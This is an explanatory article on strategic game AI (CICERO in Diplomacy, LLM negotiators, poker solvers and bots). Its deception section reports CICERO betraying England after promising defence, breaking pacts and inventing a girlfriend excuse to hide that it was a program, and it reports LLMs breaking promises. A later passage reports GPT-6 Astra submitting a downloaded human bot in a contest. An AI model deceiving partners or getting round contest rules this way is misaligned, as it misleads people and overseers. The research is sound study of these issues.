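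A model trained only in this way would produce plausible messages that had nothing to do with CICERO's plans, so the developers also gave the model an intent for each message, which is a set of orders for the sender and the recipient. For example, if the intent has CICERO's unit entering Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model should ask for that support.

The records of human games didn't include the players' intents, so the developers had to infer them. They trained another model to predict a player's orders from the conversation, using only turns that seemed honest. The orders that the two players eventually gave weren't a reliable guide to intent, because the sender might have lied or changed plans later. To find dishonest turns, the developers measured how likely a message such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn, and removed the 5% of turns where it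 was most likely.

To label a message, the researchers cut off the conversation at that point and added invented replies in which both players said they had entered the agreed orders. They used the orders the model then predicted as the intent. They checked the method on 194 hand-labelled messages. According to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, a basic model matched 77% of the labels. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages raised this to 87%, adding the invented agreements raised it to 93%, and removing the suspicious turns raised it to 97%.

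Two expert players rated the resulting messages in 126 game situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. With intents, 93% of messages were consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 83% without them. The experts rated 37% of messages as high quality with intents and 29% without. Both experts were co-authors of the paper, and they had chosen the situations because they were interesting.

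### One turn of CICERO

At the start of a turn, CICERO uses a network trained on human games to estimate the probability that a human in each player's position would make each move, based on the board, recent orders and CICERO's conversations. It keeps 35 candidate moves per player. Some come from a second network, trained in self-play, which can suggest good moves that humans rarely consider.

It then runs piKL separately for itself and each of the six other players. Conversations are private, so if CICERO and Austria agree to attack France, CICERO shouldn't predict that France will react to a plan it hasn't heard. Each run has 256 rounds and uses values of λ from 0.001 to 0.3, scaled up when the position is more uncertain.

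When another player promises a move, CICERO's human-based prediction makes that move more likely, and piKL then lowers its probability if the player would gain by doing something else. CICERO doesn't try to detect lies directly. In one example from the paper, CICERO plays France and has offered England a truce. If England agrees, CICERO predicts an 85% chance that the English fleet will withdraw, so it pulls back its own fleet and starts to move its armies elsewhere. If England replies angrily, CICERO predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and attacks first. If England agrees on condition that France also gives up its positions in Kiel and Holland, CICERO withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies where they are, because leaving would make it too vulnerable.

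The other players may also have made agreements that CICERO can't see. For example, Germany might have promised to support a French attack on either Ruhr or Munich. If CICERO predicted France and Germany independently, with even odds for each target, half of its predictions would have Germany supporting an attack that France wasn't making. CICERO therefore samples 1,000 combinations of moves and gives more weight to those that fit together, using patterns learned from human games and self-play.

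CICERO next chooses its own move, the one with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log τ(a),

where τ(a) is how likely a human would be to choose that move after the same conversations. If two moves are about equally good, this favours the one that fits what CICERO has said. But a move that is ten times less likely in light of the conversation still wins if it adds more than 0.007 to the expected score. Since an average player's score is 0.143, CICERO's own messages have only a weak hold over its orders.

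That move becomes CICERO's half of the intent for its messages. For the recipient's half, CICERO considers moves that are reasonably likely under both its piKL prediction and a model of what humans would propose, and picks the one that helps CICERO most. Because piKL accounts for the recipient's interests, the proposal is usually a move the recipient might want to make anyway.

The language model then writes several candidate messages, and a series of filters removes the bad ones:

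- Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as a wrong place name or a contradiction. The developers trained them to tell real human messages from corrupted or machine-written ones. In the games against humans, they rejected 53% of messages.
- Another check removes messages that would make CICERO's planned move seem less likely, because these probably contradict the plan. It rejected 19%.
- A third check predicts how the recipient would respond to each of eight candidates. If the choice makes a noticeable difference to CICERO's expected score, it drops the worst three. This mainly prevents CICERO from telling a player that it is about to attack them.

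Simpler rules block repeated messages and any mention of time zones, previous games and other things the program has no information about. The filters still missed some errors. In one test game, CICERO suggested that Italy move to Venice and later told Italy that it was "not a fan of the move".

CICERO revises its plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays the moves in its latest plan. In the fast games against humans, each of its six conversations ran on a separate machine, and a message took 10 to 30 seconds to generate.

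CICERO learned to estimate the value of positions through self-play without messages, because simulating whole conversations would have taken too much computation. To account for negotiation, its developers penalised departures from the combinations of moves that humans play together, which already reflect private agreements. In simulated games against six programs that imitated humans, CICERO scored an average of 32.0% with this training, compared with 25.8% when it used estimates learned only from human games.

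### Forty anonymous games

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an online league on webDiplomacy.net between 19 August and 13 October 2022. In the league's "blitz" format, players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and games ended after eight game years, so each game took under two hours. Players couldn't see each other's usernames. CICERO sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, or about 130 a game.

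CICERO averaged 25.8%, which Bakhtin and colleagues describe as more than double its human opponents' average of 12.4%. The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so CICERO's success lowered its opponents' average. CICERO scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that an average player would get.

CICERO ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which ranked 21 participants by the average of their best three games. That rule favours people who play often, and only six of the 21 played five or more games.

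This is strong evidence that CICERO was better than the average player in the league. Diplodocus's 50 games gave a standard error of about 4 points. If CICERO's scores varied as much, its standard error would be about 4.5 points, and its lead over 14.3% would be roughly two and a half standard errors. The results don't show that it was better than the best players, so the paper's title fairly describes its play as "human-level".

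The researchers didn't tell players in the league that they had faced a program until afterwards, although the website says that it takes part in AI research. They wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known program differently. In an earlier no-press study, some players had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. Nobody voiced suspicion in messages during the league games, although one player later said that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot.

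Five-minute turns may have helped CICERO in two ways. People had little time to notice odd messages or ask for explanations, and the researchers suspect that this helped to hide its mistakes. Short turns may also benefit a program that runs six conversations at once more than a person who has to type each message. In the training data, the top 5% of players sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average player.

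Longer games would also test skills that CICERO lacks. It models how a message will affect the current turn's orders, but not how it will affect a relationship several turns later. It also has no memory of people from earlier games. Opponents in an anonymous league couldn't use such memories either, but among people who play together regularly, a player's reputation affects who will trust them.

### Did CICERO win by talking?

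CICERO may have won mainly through good tactics, with its messages doing little more than keeping other players friendly. In games where nobody could send messages, Diplodocus-High averaged a score of 27% against humans, slightly more than CICERO, so planning alone can produce scores this high under those rules. The two results come from different games with different opponents, so they don't show that CICERO's conversations were useless. A silent player would probably do worse if everyone else were negotiating.

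The researchers' simulations support that last point. Programs that sent no messages did poorly against six programs that imitated humans, however good their tactics were. But the simulations don't show that the content of the messages mattered. Scores rose with the number of messages, and removing the intents or filters didn't hurt CICERO's results, apparently because it could then send more messages. The imitation programs had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so they cooperated with anyone who wrote often enough. Against six copies of CICERO, sending more messages made almost no difference. Humans are unlikely to be as easy to win over as the imitation programs, so neither result settles whether the content mattered.

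The orders in the league games are better evidence, and they show that CICERO's conversations improved its coordination with other players. Its final orders included more effective support between players than the orders it had planned before negotiating, and more than a strong no-press program would have given in the same positions. It still coordinated less well than pairs of humans did, even though it outscored most human players, which suggests that its tactics accounted for much of its advantage. The next section covers the findings of other researchers who examined CICERO's communication directly in 2024.

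### What came after CICERO

Later programs have relied more on general-purpose language models. *DipLLM* (2025) trains Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, to play no-press Diplomacy. The program describes the board in words, and the model chooses orders one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. Each training example pairs an order with an estimate of its value, so the model still learns from calculations about the game as well as from text.

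*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) departs further from CICERO's design. It provides prompts that let any language model play the full game, including negotiation. CICERO uses a planner to choose moves and a language model to put them into words, whereas here one general-purpose model both negotiates and writes the orders. After each round of talks, the prompts instruct it to summarise what the players agreed, list the agreements it intends to keep and classify each other player on a scale from enemy to ally. The model doesn't see the full conversation when it writes its orders, so the summary has to include anything important.

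This approach makes it much easier to test new models, because researchers don't have to collect millions of messages or train a separate planner for the game. But it drops the features that kept CICERO's messages consistent with its plans and its plans close to how people play. A general-purpose model may have picked up human conventions from its training text, but only games with people can show whether it has learned them well enough for allies to rely on it.

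## Did these programs learn to deceive?

Poker, Stratego and Diplomacy all allow players to mislead each other, so a program that plays these games well will do things that look like deception. Deception can mean concealment, misleading play or lying. Concealment means acting unpredictably enough that opponents learn little about a hidden hand, piece or plan. Misleading play means acting so that an opponent forms a false belief, because that belief helps the player. Lying about a plan means telling another player you will do one thing when you intend to do another.

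In the survey *AI Deception* (2023, published in *Patterns* in 2024), Park, Goldstein and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs as a means to some end other than the truth. They deliberately leave out whether a program has beliefs or goals of its own, because they care about the effects of its behaviour. By this definition, misleading play and lying are deception, but concealment alone is not.

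### Bluffs, feints and disguised pieces

Park and colleagues count Pluribus's bluffs as deception because they led humans to fold. But a bluff can work without creating a false belief. In the first section's betting game, a caller who knows exactly how often the bettor bluffs still can't profit by calling. Pluribus learned to bluff against copies of itself that adjusted to its bluffs, so training would have tended to eliminate bluffs that worked only on misinformed opponents. The humans who folded may well have misjudged its cards, but its strategy didn't depend on that, so its bluffing is mostly a way of concealing its cards.

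Feints in StarCraft II look more like misleading play. Park and colleagues, citing a 2019 article by the journalist Kelsey Piper, report that AlphaStar sent forces to an area as a distraction, with no intention of attacking there. But a replay is weak evidence of intention, because a planned feint looks the same as an attack the program started and then abandoned. AlphaStar also learned from human games, so it may have copied its feints from people.

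DeepNash, the Stratego program, sometimes chased a strong enemy piece with an unrevealed Scout. Players normally chase a piece only with a stronger one, so an opponent may mistake the Scout for a Marshal and retreat or send the Spy after it. DeepNash doesn't explicitly estimate what its opponent believes, and learned only that such moves tend to win. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* separates this kind of deception, learned by trial and error, from deception by an agent that works out what others will infer. It puts CICERO in the trial-and-error group, but CICERO fits poorly there because it predicts how each candidate message will change the recipient's orders.

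### The dispute over CICERO's honesty

In their 2022 paper on CICERO, Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its messages to make it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They recognised that basing its messages on its real plans could reveal those plans to an enemy. Noam Brown, one of the developers, explained in Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* that early versions lied more and played badly. The team added filters against the most extreme deception, and the results improved.

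Park and colleagues searched the game transcripts and found conduct that the 2022 paper had not reported. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because CICERO promised to defend England after planning the invasion with Germany.

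In one game, CICERO agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria in another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, CICERO replied that it had expected Russia to betray it. When CICERO's computers failed for ten minutes, it told a player who asked about its absence that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

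Meta didn't contest these findings when the news agency AFP reported them, according to Inquirer's *AI is already deceiving us, experts warn*. The company replied that CICERO was purely a research project and that its models could only play Diplomacy. The developers had already defended CICERO more fully in a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, posting as MetaAI_Official. One wrote that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed because it may change its mind, but that it never lies to mislead. Another, Andrew Goff, said that the team could see CICERO's plans and that CICERO "meant" its messages when it sent them.

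*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this defence to the North Sea case and finds that it could be literally true. CICERO recalculates its plan after every message it sends or receives, so it may have planned to support England when it promised to and dropped the plan a moment later. The post calls this an absurd way to think about deception, because an intention that changes every few seconds is hardly an intention. It compares two people who back out of sharing a flat. One had already signed for another place but kept pretending, to avoid an awkward conversation. The other meant to share but was then offered a job in a different town. An honest person in the second position would tell the prospective flatmate straight away.

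CICERO usually didn't warn other players when its plans changed, partly because one of its filters tends to drop messages that would reveal a coming attack. It could therefore make a sincere promise, change its plan, and leave the other player relying on the promise.

CICERO may have made some promises that never matched a plan. Its planner chose orders only for the current turn. For later turns, the language model received orders predicted by a model that imitates humans. A promise to keep the peace next year was therefore closer to a guess at what a human would offer in that position, and nothing in the program made CICERO keep it. This could account for many broken non-aggression pacts, which are meant to last several turns.

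A change of plan can't explain the phone excuse, which could never have been true. CICERO had no information about the outage, so its language model probably wrote what a human player might have written. The answer also helped hide that CICERO was a program.

Park and colleagues conclude that AI systems can "unexpectedly learn to deceive" even when their developers try to make them honest. The transcripts support the claim that CICERO misled people, but it is doubtful that it learned to do so. CICERO's reinforcement learning took place in games without messages, so training never rewarded it for lying. Its language model learned from human players, some of whom were lying, and its planner could choose moves that contradicted the language model's messages.

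### Wongkamjan and colleagues' games

A handful of examples can't show how often CICERO misled people, or whether it did so more than human players do. To measure this, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games with over 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four humans, and copies of CICERO filled the other seats. The researchers recruited the humans from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game and told them in advance that they would face a program. Before each turn's ten minutes of negotiation, the players entered the orders they planned to give. They then marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie.

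To compare what players said with what they did, the researchers trained a parser to extract the moves a message refers to. They counted a commitment as broken when a player promised or agreed to make a move and then didn't order it. They counted persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. For CICERO, the researchers took the original plan from its internal records.

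| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Successful attempts to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |
| Human to CICERO | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| CICERO to human | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| CICERO to CICERO | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |

CICERO won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that it won through strategy while deceiving and persuading less than humans did. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that CICERO "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous".

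The evidence on persuasion is fairly good. When the researchers checked a sample, 81% of the successes their method flagged were real, and humans were about twice as likely as CICERO to persuade another human. The evidence on broken commitments is weaker, because only 51% of the flagged cases were real. CICERO also sent about twice as many messages per seat as humans did, and many of them may have contained no promise. Per seat rather than per message, CICERO had 1.3 flagged broken commitments a game and humans had 1.4. The study gives no sign that CICERO broke its word more than people did, but it doesn't clearly show that CICERO broke it less.

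Humans marked 5.3% of their messages to CICERO as lies (273 messages) and 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 messages). Wongkamjan and colleagues report 3.7% and 0.6% because they divide both counts by all the messages humans sent. This overstates the ratio between the two rates, since humans sent far more messages to CICERO than to each other. The researchers suggest that people lied to CICERO more readily because they believed it would not hold a grudge. By the end of a game, most players could tell which opponents were programs.

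CICERO couldn't label its own lies, so there is no matching figure for it. Humans suspected that 14.4% of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans, but they were poor judges. They spotted only five of the 45 lies other humans told them and suspected 157 messages that the senders had not marked as lies.

The researchers also ran 180 games among copies of CICERO, in which three of the seven copies could send messages. Some sent CICERO's usual messages, some sent only the parts about game moves, and some sent random messages from old games. The best type of message gained 0.2 supply centres over random messages, with a margin of error that included zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 centres. Conversation seems to matter little among copies of CICERO, but the copies were harder to persuade than people.

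### Language models at the Diplomacy board

*Democratizing Diplomacy* measured how often general-purpose language models broke their promises. Each model played France in eight games. One judge identified the model's promises, and another checked them against its next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. The promises they broke most often were to support another player or join an attack.

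These figures are not comparable with CICERO's rate of about 1%, which is a share of all messages, including the many that promise nothing. The second judge also counted indirect violations and failures to act, so forgotten promises counted as broken. The models could have forgotten some promises, because they see only a summary of the talks when they write their orders. The researchers describe the results as preliminary and as evidence of inconsistency.

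*When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in six other games, in which agents made private plans as well as public commitments. Every model kept almost all of its commitments in some games and broke almost all of them in others. When agents broke a commitment, their private plans had usually already described doing so. In one case, though, insincere announcements benefited every player. Five copies of Llama repeatedly announced "expensive" and played "cheap", and each earned 3 points a round instead of the 2 it would have earned in equilibrium.

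*PieArena* (2026) measured how often models lied in business-style negotiations. The rate was about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 11% for Grok 4. Grok 4's results were still competitive, so a model doesn't have to lie often to negotiate well.

### What would show intent?

The most direct evidence of whether a false promise was a lie is the program's plan when it made the promise. CICERO's plans are explicit lists of orders, so anyone with its records could check them against its messages. Goff's defence relied on such records, while Park and colleagues worked from transcripts, which show only what CICERO said and did. If CICERO was already planning to help Germany attack when it made the North Sea promise, the promise was a lie, but if it was planning to support England, it later changed its plan without telling England.

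Language models often write out their reasoning, but what they write may not be the real cause of what they do. Park and colleagues describe a model that gave an elaborate explanation for picking a suspect in a crime, although tests showed that it had chosen by race. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) used a language model to grade the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements by nine models. The scale runs from no mention of the announcement to strategic reasoning, such as noting that others can't observe the deviation. Strategic reasoning is good evidence of a lie, but a model that doesn't mention its announcement may have forgotten it.

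A stronger test is to change the game so that the listener's response no longer affects the program's score. If the program then stops making false promises, the promises probably served to influence the listener. This evidence wouldn't satisfy everyone. Language Log's *AI deception?* objects to saying that AI systems lie "on purpose" without seriously discussing whether they can have intentions.

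### Does it matter that the rules allow it?

Diplomacy players know that agreements in the game are not binding. One contributor to *On the Diplomacy AI*, an online discussion of CICERO, compares its betrayals to those of a computer opponent in *Civilization* that sometimes attacks despite a peace treaty, and doubts that "deception" is the right word. That the rules allow broken promises is a good reason not to blame a player for breaking one. But the rules don't change what the other player believed, so they can't settle whether the program misled anyone.

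The rules also don't cover everything CICERO did. Players had accepted that others might lie about their moves, but nobody had told them that one player in their game was a program. The researchers asked for consent to publish the players' conversations only after the experiment.

Permission matters more when researchers use a game to predict how a model will behave elsewhere. The instructions in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) tell models that their messages are not binding and that they may act differently from what they say. A model that then breaks its word is doing something it was told it could do, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that people expect it to keep. Running the same games with and without that instruction would show how much of the promise-breaking depends on permission.

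## How have solvers changed the way experts play poker?

Poker professionals now study with solvers, programs that do a small part of what Libratus did, but on a home computer instead of a supercomputer. A solver computes a near-equilibrium strategy for one situation at a time, using self-play algorithms such as CFR. Players call near-equilibrium play "game theory optimal", or GTO. According to The Ritz Herald's *Are AI Solvers Breaking the Online Poker Market?*, the first widely used solver, PioSOLVER, came out in 2015.

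### What a solver takes in and gives out

The user gives the solver the public cards, the size of the pot, the chips each player has left (the stack depth), the bet sizes each player may use, and a range for each player, which lists the hands that player could hold and how likely each one is. Better Poker's *What a Solver Actually Computes* explains that the solver reports how far its solution is from equilibrium as a percentage of the pot. Jeskola, which sells a solver called Jesolver, lists three examples solved to within 0.05% of the pot, or three cents in a $60 pot. On these, PioSOLVER took 7 to 41 minutes and Jesolver took 32 seconds to 10 minutes.

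The solution gives the probability of each action for every hand in the range. In an example from PokerSkill's *Poker solver*, a player with one hand should check 49% of the time, bet small 22%, bet big 28% and bet more than the pot 1%. All four actions earn about the same with that hand, as with the bluffs in the first section's betting game, but opponents can exploit a player who ignores the proportions.

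A solver can recommend only bets that the user has listed. *UPI documentation*, a manual of solver commands, describes a setting that leaves out donk bets after the first three public cards (the flop) and nearly halves the game tree. A player who uses this setting to save time can't learn from the solution whether a donk bet would have been better.

Many players study solutions that others have already computed. GTO Wizard, a subscription service, includes a trainer that deals practice hands and grades each decision immediately. The service also checks hands the player has already played. Pitt and Robinson call it the industry's leading tool in *GTO Wizard Review 2026* (2026), though their page also offers readers a discount on it.

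### One flop, from input to lesson

Suppose the player one seat before the dealer raises and only the big blind calls. Both started with 100 big blinds, and the flop is a king, a seven and a two of three different suits. In the solver data from Quintace's *Verified Theory*, the raiser bets 83.6% of the time, and the average bet is 2.4 big blinds. If the raise was to 2.5 big blinds, the pot is 5.5, so the average bet is less than half the pot.

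Small, frequent bets work here because about 61% of all possible hands have no pair on this flop. A bet of 2.4 big blinds into a pot of 5.5 with a worthless hand makes an immediate profit if the opponent folds more than 30% of the time. If the big blind folded every hand without a pair and called with the rest, the raiser would win about 2.4 big blinds on average by betting any two cards. The big blind therefore has to continue with many hands that have no pair yet, which is why solvers recommend a wide defence. Quintace's raiser bets only 32.2% of the time on a flop of king, nine and four in a single suit, which helps more of the big blind's hands.

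Changing one input to a solver can substantially change its advice. Better Poker solved a king-seven-two flop with the raiser in the dealer's seat. The raiser bet 90% of the time against a normal range for the big blind, but often checked against an artificially tight range containing fewer weak hands. The lesson is to bet small and often on such flops against opponents who call raises with many weak hands, because tighter opponents miss the flop less often.

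A solver with fixed starting ranges does the unsafe subgame solving described earlier with the coin game, because it assumes that both players reached the flop with the ranges the user specified. Its answers are more robust after that point. A reader asked the coach Andrew Brokos whether to respond differently to ordinary bets if opponents never make oversized ones. Brokos replied in *TPE Theory* that the solver's response to a bet size is valid whatever range the opponent is really betting. He is right that, if the starting ranges are accurate, the opponent can't gain by betting different hands. A player who knows what the opponent is doing wrong may still be able to win more with another response.

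### Do players learn principles or memorise answers?

Nobody could memorise everything a solver recommends, because even if hands that differ only in their suits count as the same, there are about 1.29 million combinations of private cards and flop for each betting sequence. According to Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, professionals memorise the recommendations for simple and common situations and draw broader lessons from the rare, complicated ones.

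In a press feature quoted by the blog New Savanna (2022), Doug Polk, who played against Claudico, complains that poker used to reward the most creative problem-solver but now rewards "who can memorize the most stuff and apply it". Piotrek Lopusiewicz, who wrote PioSOLVER, replies in the same feature that solvers continue a longer pattern of new technology in poker.

Solvers also make principles hard to learn because they don't explain their answers. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) calls them "silent oracles" that might prescribe betting 33.4% of the time without giving a reason a person could use. Ganzfried and Chiswick's *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) uses machine learning on strong game-theoretic strategies to find a rule that people can easily apply, and reports that it does significantly better than the best earlier rule.

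### What is known about the change in expert play?

Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, has described how the use of very large bets changed. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), he recalls Libratus going all-in to win a pot of $100 to $200, and a professional with the second-best possible hand taking minutes to decide whether to call. Top players had ignored such bets for years because they associated them with bad players. Brown says that all professionals now train with bots and that the game has changed a lot since 2017.

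The former professional Liv Boeree told Scientific American that players who refused to work with solvers mostly "got left behind". The feature quoted by New Savanna reports that high-stakes games have become much tougher and the best players' advantage over good ones has narrowed, but that tactics in most lower-stakes games look much the same as before.

These accounts are plausible, but they are testimony, some of it from people who built or sold the software. The evidence that solvers led people to use small bets, wide defence and donk bets is weaker still, because it mostly describes what the programs do. There seems to be no published study that uses hand records to measure how professionals' play changed after solvers spread. Kreiss's bachelor's thesis compared online play before the flop in 2009 and 2015, which is too early to show much effect from a program released in 2015.

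Researchers have measured a similar change in Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that professionals' decisions improved significantly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016. More novel moves may explain part of the improvement. The researchers conclude that players learned ideas from the machines and then developed new ones of their own. This account is more hopeful than Polk's, although it concerns a different game.

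Poker is harder to study this way. A Go record shows everything the players knew, so a strong program can judge each move. Most poker records leave out the cards that players folded. Researchers can also learn little from a single action when a player is supposed to randomise. If a player bets a third of the time in a given situation, a researcher would need about 340 examples to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) proposes an open database of hands, like those that chess players have, which would make such studies easier.

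### Why do professionals still depart from equilibrium?

Professionals depart from equilibrium to win more from opponents who make mistakes, but they can then lose more if those opponents adjust. In the first section's betting game, if the bettor bluffs too rarely, with only a quarter of the losing hands, a caller who always folds gains 0.125 of the pot over equilibrium play. If the bettor notices and starts bluffing every time, the caller does 0.25 worse than in equilibrium. Against a bettor who might switch, always folding beats equilibrium play on average only if the bettor keeps bluffing too rarely more than two thirds of the time. Calling a quarter of the bets, instead of the equilibrium half, halves both the gain and the risk.

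The former professional Igor Kurganov told Scientific American that he makes fewer such adjustments against players who seem at least as good as he is. Some teachers advise playing close to equilibrium at the start of a tournament and adjusting only after watching how opponents play.

In *Exploiting GTO Bet Sizing*, the professional Phil Galfond gives the example of a player who holds an ace and a queen on a flop of king, queen and five, facing a strong opponent's $170 bet into a $230 pot. In theory the player should call, but Galfond first asks how this opponent chooses bet sizes. If there were no more betting, a call would win $400 or lose $170, so it would need to win about 30% of the time to break even. If the opponent makes this bet mostly with strong hands and the call wins only 20% of the time, it loses $56 on average.

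In *Don't Play Like a Solver (But Think Like a Solver)*, Galfond argues that opponents can attack more freely when a player never adjusts. This can help them against a human who imitates a solver imperfectly, though it would not help against a true equilibrium strategy in a two-player game. Galfond notes that humans are not even close to being solvers. He still recommends learning the optimal strategy, because a player needs it to recognise mistakes.

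The strongest programs don't adapt to individual opponents in this way. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes an attempt to learn about an opponent from earlier hands. The researchers hope this will lead to tools that find weaknesses in human play.

### Using a solver during a hand

Poker sites allow players to study with solvers but forbid real-time assistance, their term for consulting one while playing. According to Pokerati's *RTA in Poker* (2026), the simplest kind is a chart of which hands to play before the flop. Some cheats type the current hand into a solver, while others use software that reads the table automatically and displays the answer.

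In September 2020, the site GGPoker banned 40 accounts for real-time assistance and warned another 40. *GGPoker Bans 13 Players after Real-Time Analysis Investigation* (2020) reports that the site confiscated $1,175,305 from 13 of the banned accounts to return to other players. A month earlier, housemates of a German high-stakes player had accused him of using a "dream machine", a database of thousands of solved situations, according to Casino News Blogger's *GGPoker bans 40 accounts for using Real Time Assistance* (2020).

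GGPoker said that it first checked whether an account had played close to equilibrium and then looked at other factors. Those other factors matter because an honest expert may also play like a solver in common situations. Close agreement over many rare situations would be stronger evidence of cheating. Pokerati says that sites can also search solver records to see whether a player looked up a hand while playing it. GGPoker, working with GTO Wizard, later closed 31 accounts, according to GetWPT's *Fedor Holz Says WSOP Bans Are Coming for Online Poker Cheaters*.

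Win rates are much less useful for catching solver users. If results vary as much as in the simulation of heads-up play described earlier, with a standard deviation of 13 big blinds a hand, the average over 32,780 hands has a standard error of about 72 mbb/hand, so a good professional's win rate of 50 mbb/hand would not stand out. Someone who can see opponents' cards may win by enough to be noticed. Infobae's *Asistente de IA descubrió un programa espía que dejaba ver las cartas* (2026) describes a case in which spyware hidden in poker software let an attacker see high-stakes players' screens. The coach Patrick Howard had flagged the suspect after reviewing 32,780 hands.

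### Bots and the online game

Bots replace the human player. *The Russian Bot Army That Conquered Online Poker* (Chellel, Rudnitsky and Swarovskaya, 2024) investigates Bot Farm Corporation, a group in Siberia that grew out of the work of mathematically gifted students. According to UKNIP's *Will AI Help or Hurt Poker Players*, the group's programs imitated mouse movements, wrote convincing chat messages and varied how long they took to act. Some bots also share their cards with one another, which gives them an advantage that players cannot match by studying with solvers. Card Player reports that sites train machine-learning systems to spot bots by signs such as overly consistent bet sizes and inhumanly fast reactions.

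Nobody outside the poker companies knows how common bots are, and even the published cases are very uncertain. Mullan (2026), in *QQPK Poker Bot Claims*, describes an anonymous analyst's study of three months of tournaments on QQPK, a site aimed mostly at Asian players. The analyst concluded that bots had played about 17.5 million of 24 million hands, counting each player's hand separately, and published 11,469 suspected account names. The same filters found no matches in a similar amount of PokerStars data, so they are unlikely to be simply flagging ordinary players. But players on the two sites may differ, and nobody has independently verified the results. QQPK has not denied that bots were present, and it banned 724 accounts and promised $300,000 in compensation.

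Bots may also drive hobbyists away from online poker. Newser's *Bots Threaten the Future of Online Poker* (2024) summarises Chellel's argument that these players are tired of losing and are leaving. Professionals earn their profits from them, and the sites take a share of the pots they play. Live poker seems to have been less affected. Boeree told Scientific American that the World Series of Poker was attracting record numbers of players.

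The spyware case has made outside checks harder. In October 2026, GGPoker banned third-party programs from running alongside its own software and said it would look for abnormal win rates. The ban covers tracking tools such as PokerTracker, the kind of software the QQPK analysis relied on. Americas Cardroom (2026) says its network is considering a similar ban. Researchers trying to repeat the Go study for poker would also find it harder to collect hands without the sites' cooperation.

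## What do these results say about strategic ability outside games?

The winning programs had several advantages that most real conflicts don't offer. The rules were fixed, so a program knew every action the other side could take, and the rules assigned a payoff to every ending. A fast, exact simulator let the programs practise for millions or even billions of games. The strongest guarantees also required two sides with opposed interests. The table compares heads-up poker with four other activities.

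| Activity | Rules and possible actions | Payoff | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads-up poker | Fixed and complete | Chips | Unlimited exact hands |
| Negotiation | Either side can raise new issues or walk away | Partly shared, and often private | No accurate simulator of people |
| Financial markets | Mostly published, but other traders keep changing | Money | Past prices, which don't react to new orders |
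| Cyber defence | Attackers can use flaws that nobody has listed | Damage that is hard to price | Simplified copies of networks |
| War | Weapons, allies and aims can all change | Disputed | Wargames and few real cases |

Markets look most like a game, because profit is easy to measure, but it is hard for a program to practice trading realistically. Suppose a program replays last year's prices and learns to make $10,000 by buying 100,000 shares at $10 and selling them at $10.10. In the real market, such a large order might push the price to $10.10 before the program had finished buying.

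In cyber defence, a simulated network contains only the weaknesses its designers thought of. StarSkirmish, a contest in which language models have an hour to write a program that plays the original StarCraft, provides a small example of a system acting outside the intended rules. According to Spider's Web's *Model OpenAI dostał lanie w grze. Potem zrobił coś bardzo ludzkiego* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was struggling against the best programs written by people when it downloaded one of them, Stardust, and entered that instead. The organiser, Kai McPheeters, removed the downloaded code and reported a few hours later that Astra's own program could beat opponents in the top category. AlphaStar could not have done the same, because it could act only within the game.

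Negotiation and war also lack agreed payoffs. A planner would have to put a number on losing a province or 10,000 soldiers before a solver could start, and the recommended strategy would depend on that number.

### Uses outside games so far

Brown and Sandholm presented Libratus's methods as not specific to poker and suggested uses ranging from negotiation to military planning. Sandholm founded two companies, Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, which license game-solving code from his laboratory. In January 2019, Tom Simonite reported in Wired that Strategy Robot had received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million. The contract shows that the Army thought the approach was promising, but there seems to be no public test of whether the company's software plans better than officers do.

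Martin Schmid, who worked on DeepStack and Student of Games, co-founded EquiLibre Technologies, a Prague company that applies related methods to trading. A successful trading firm has good reason to keep its methods and results private, so outsiders can't tell how much the game research contributes to its trading.

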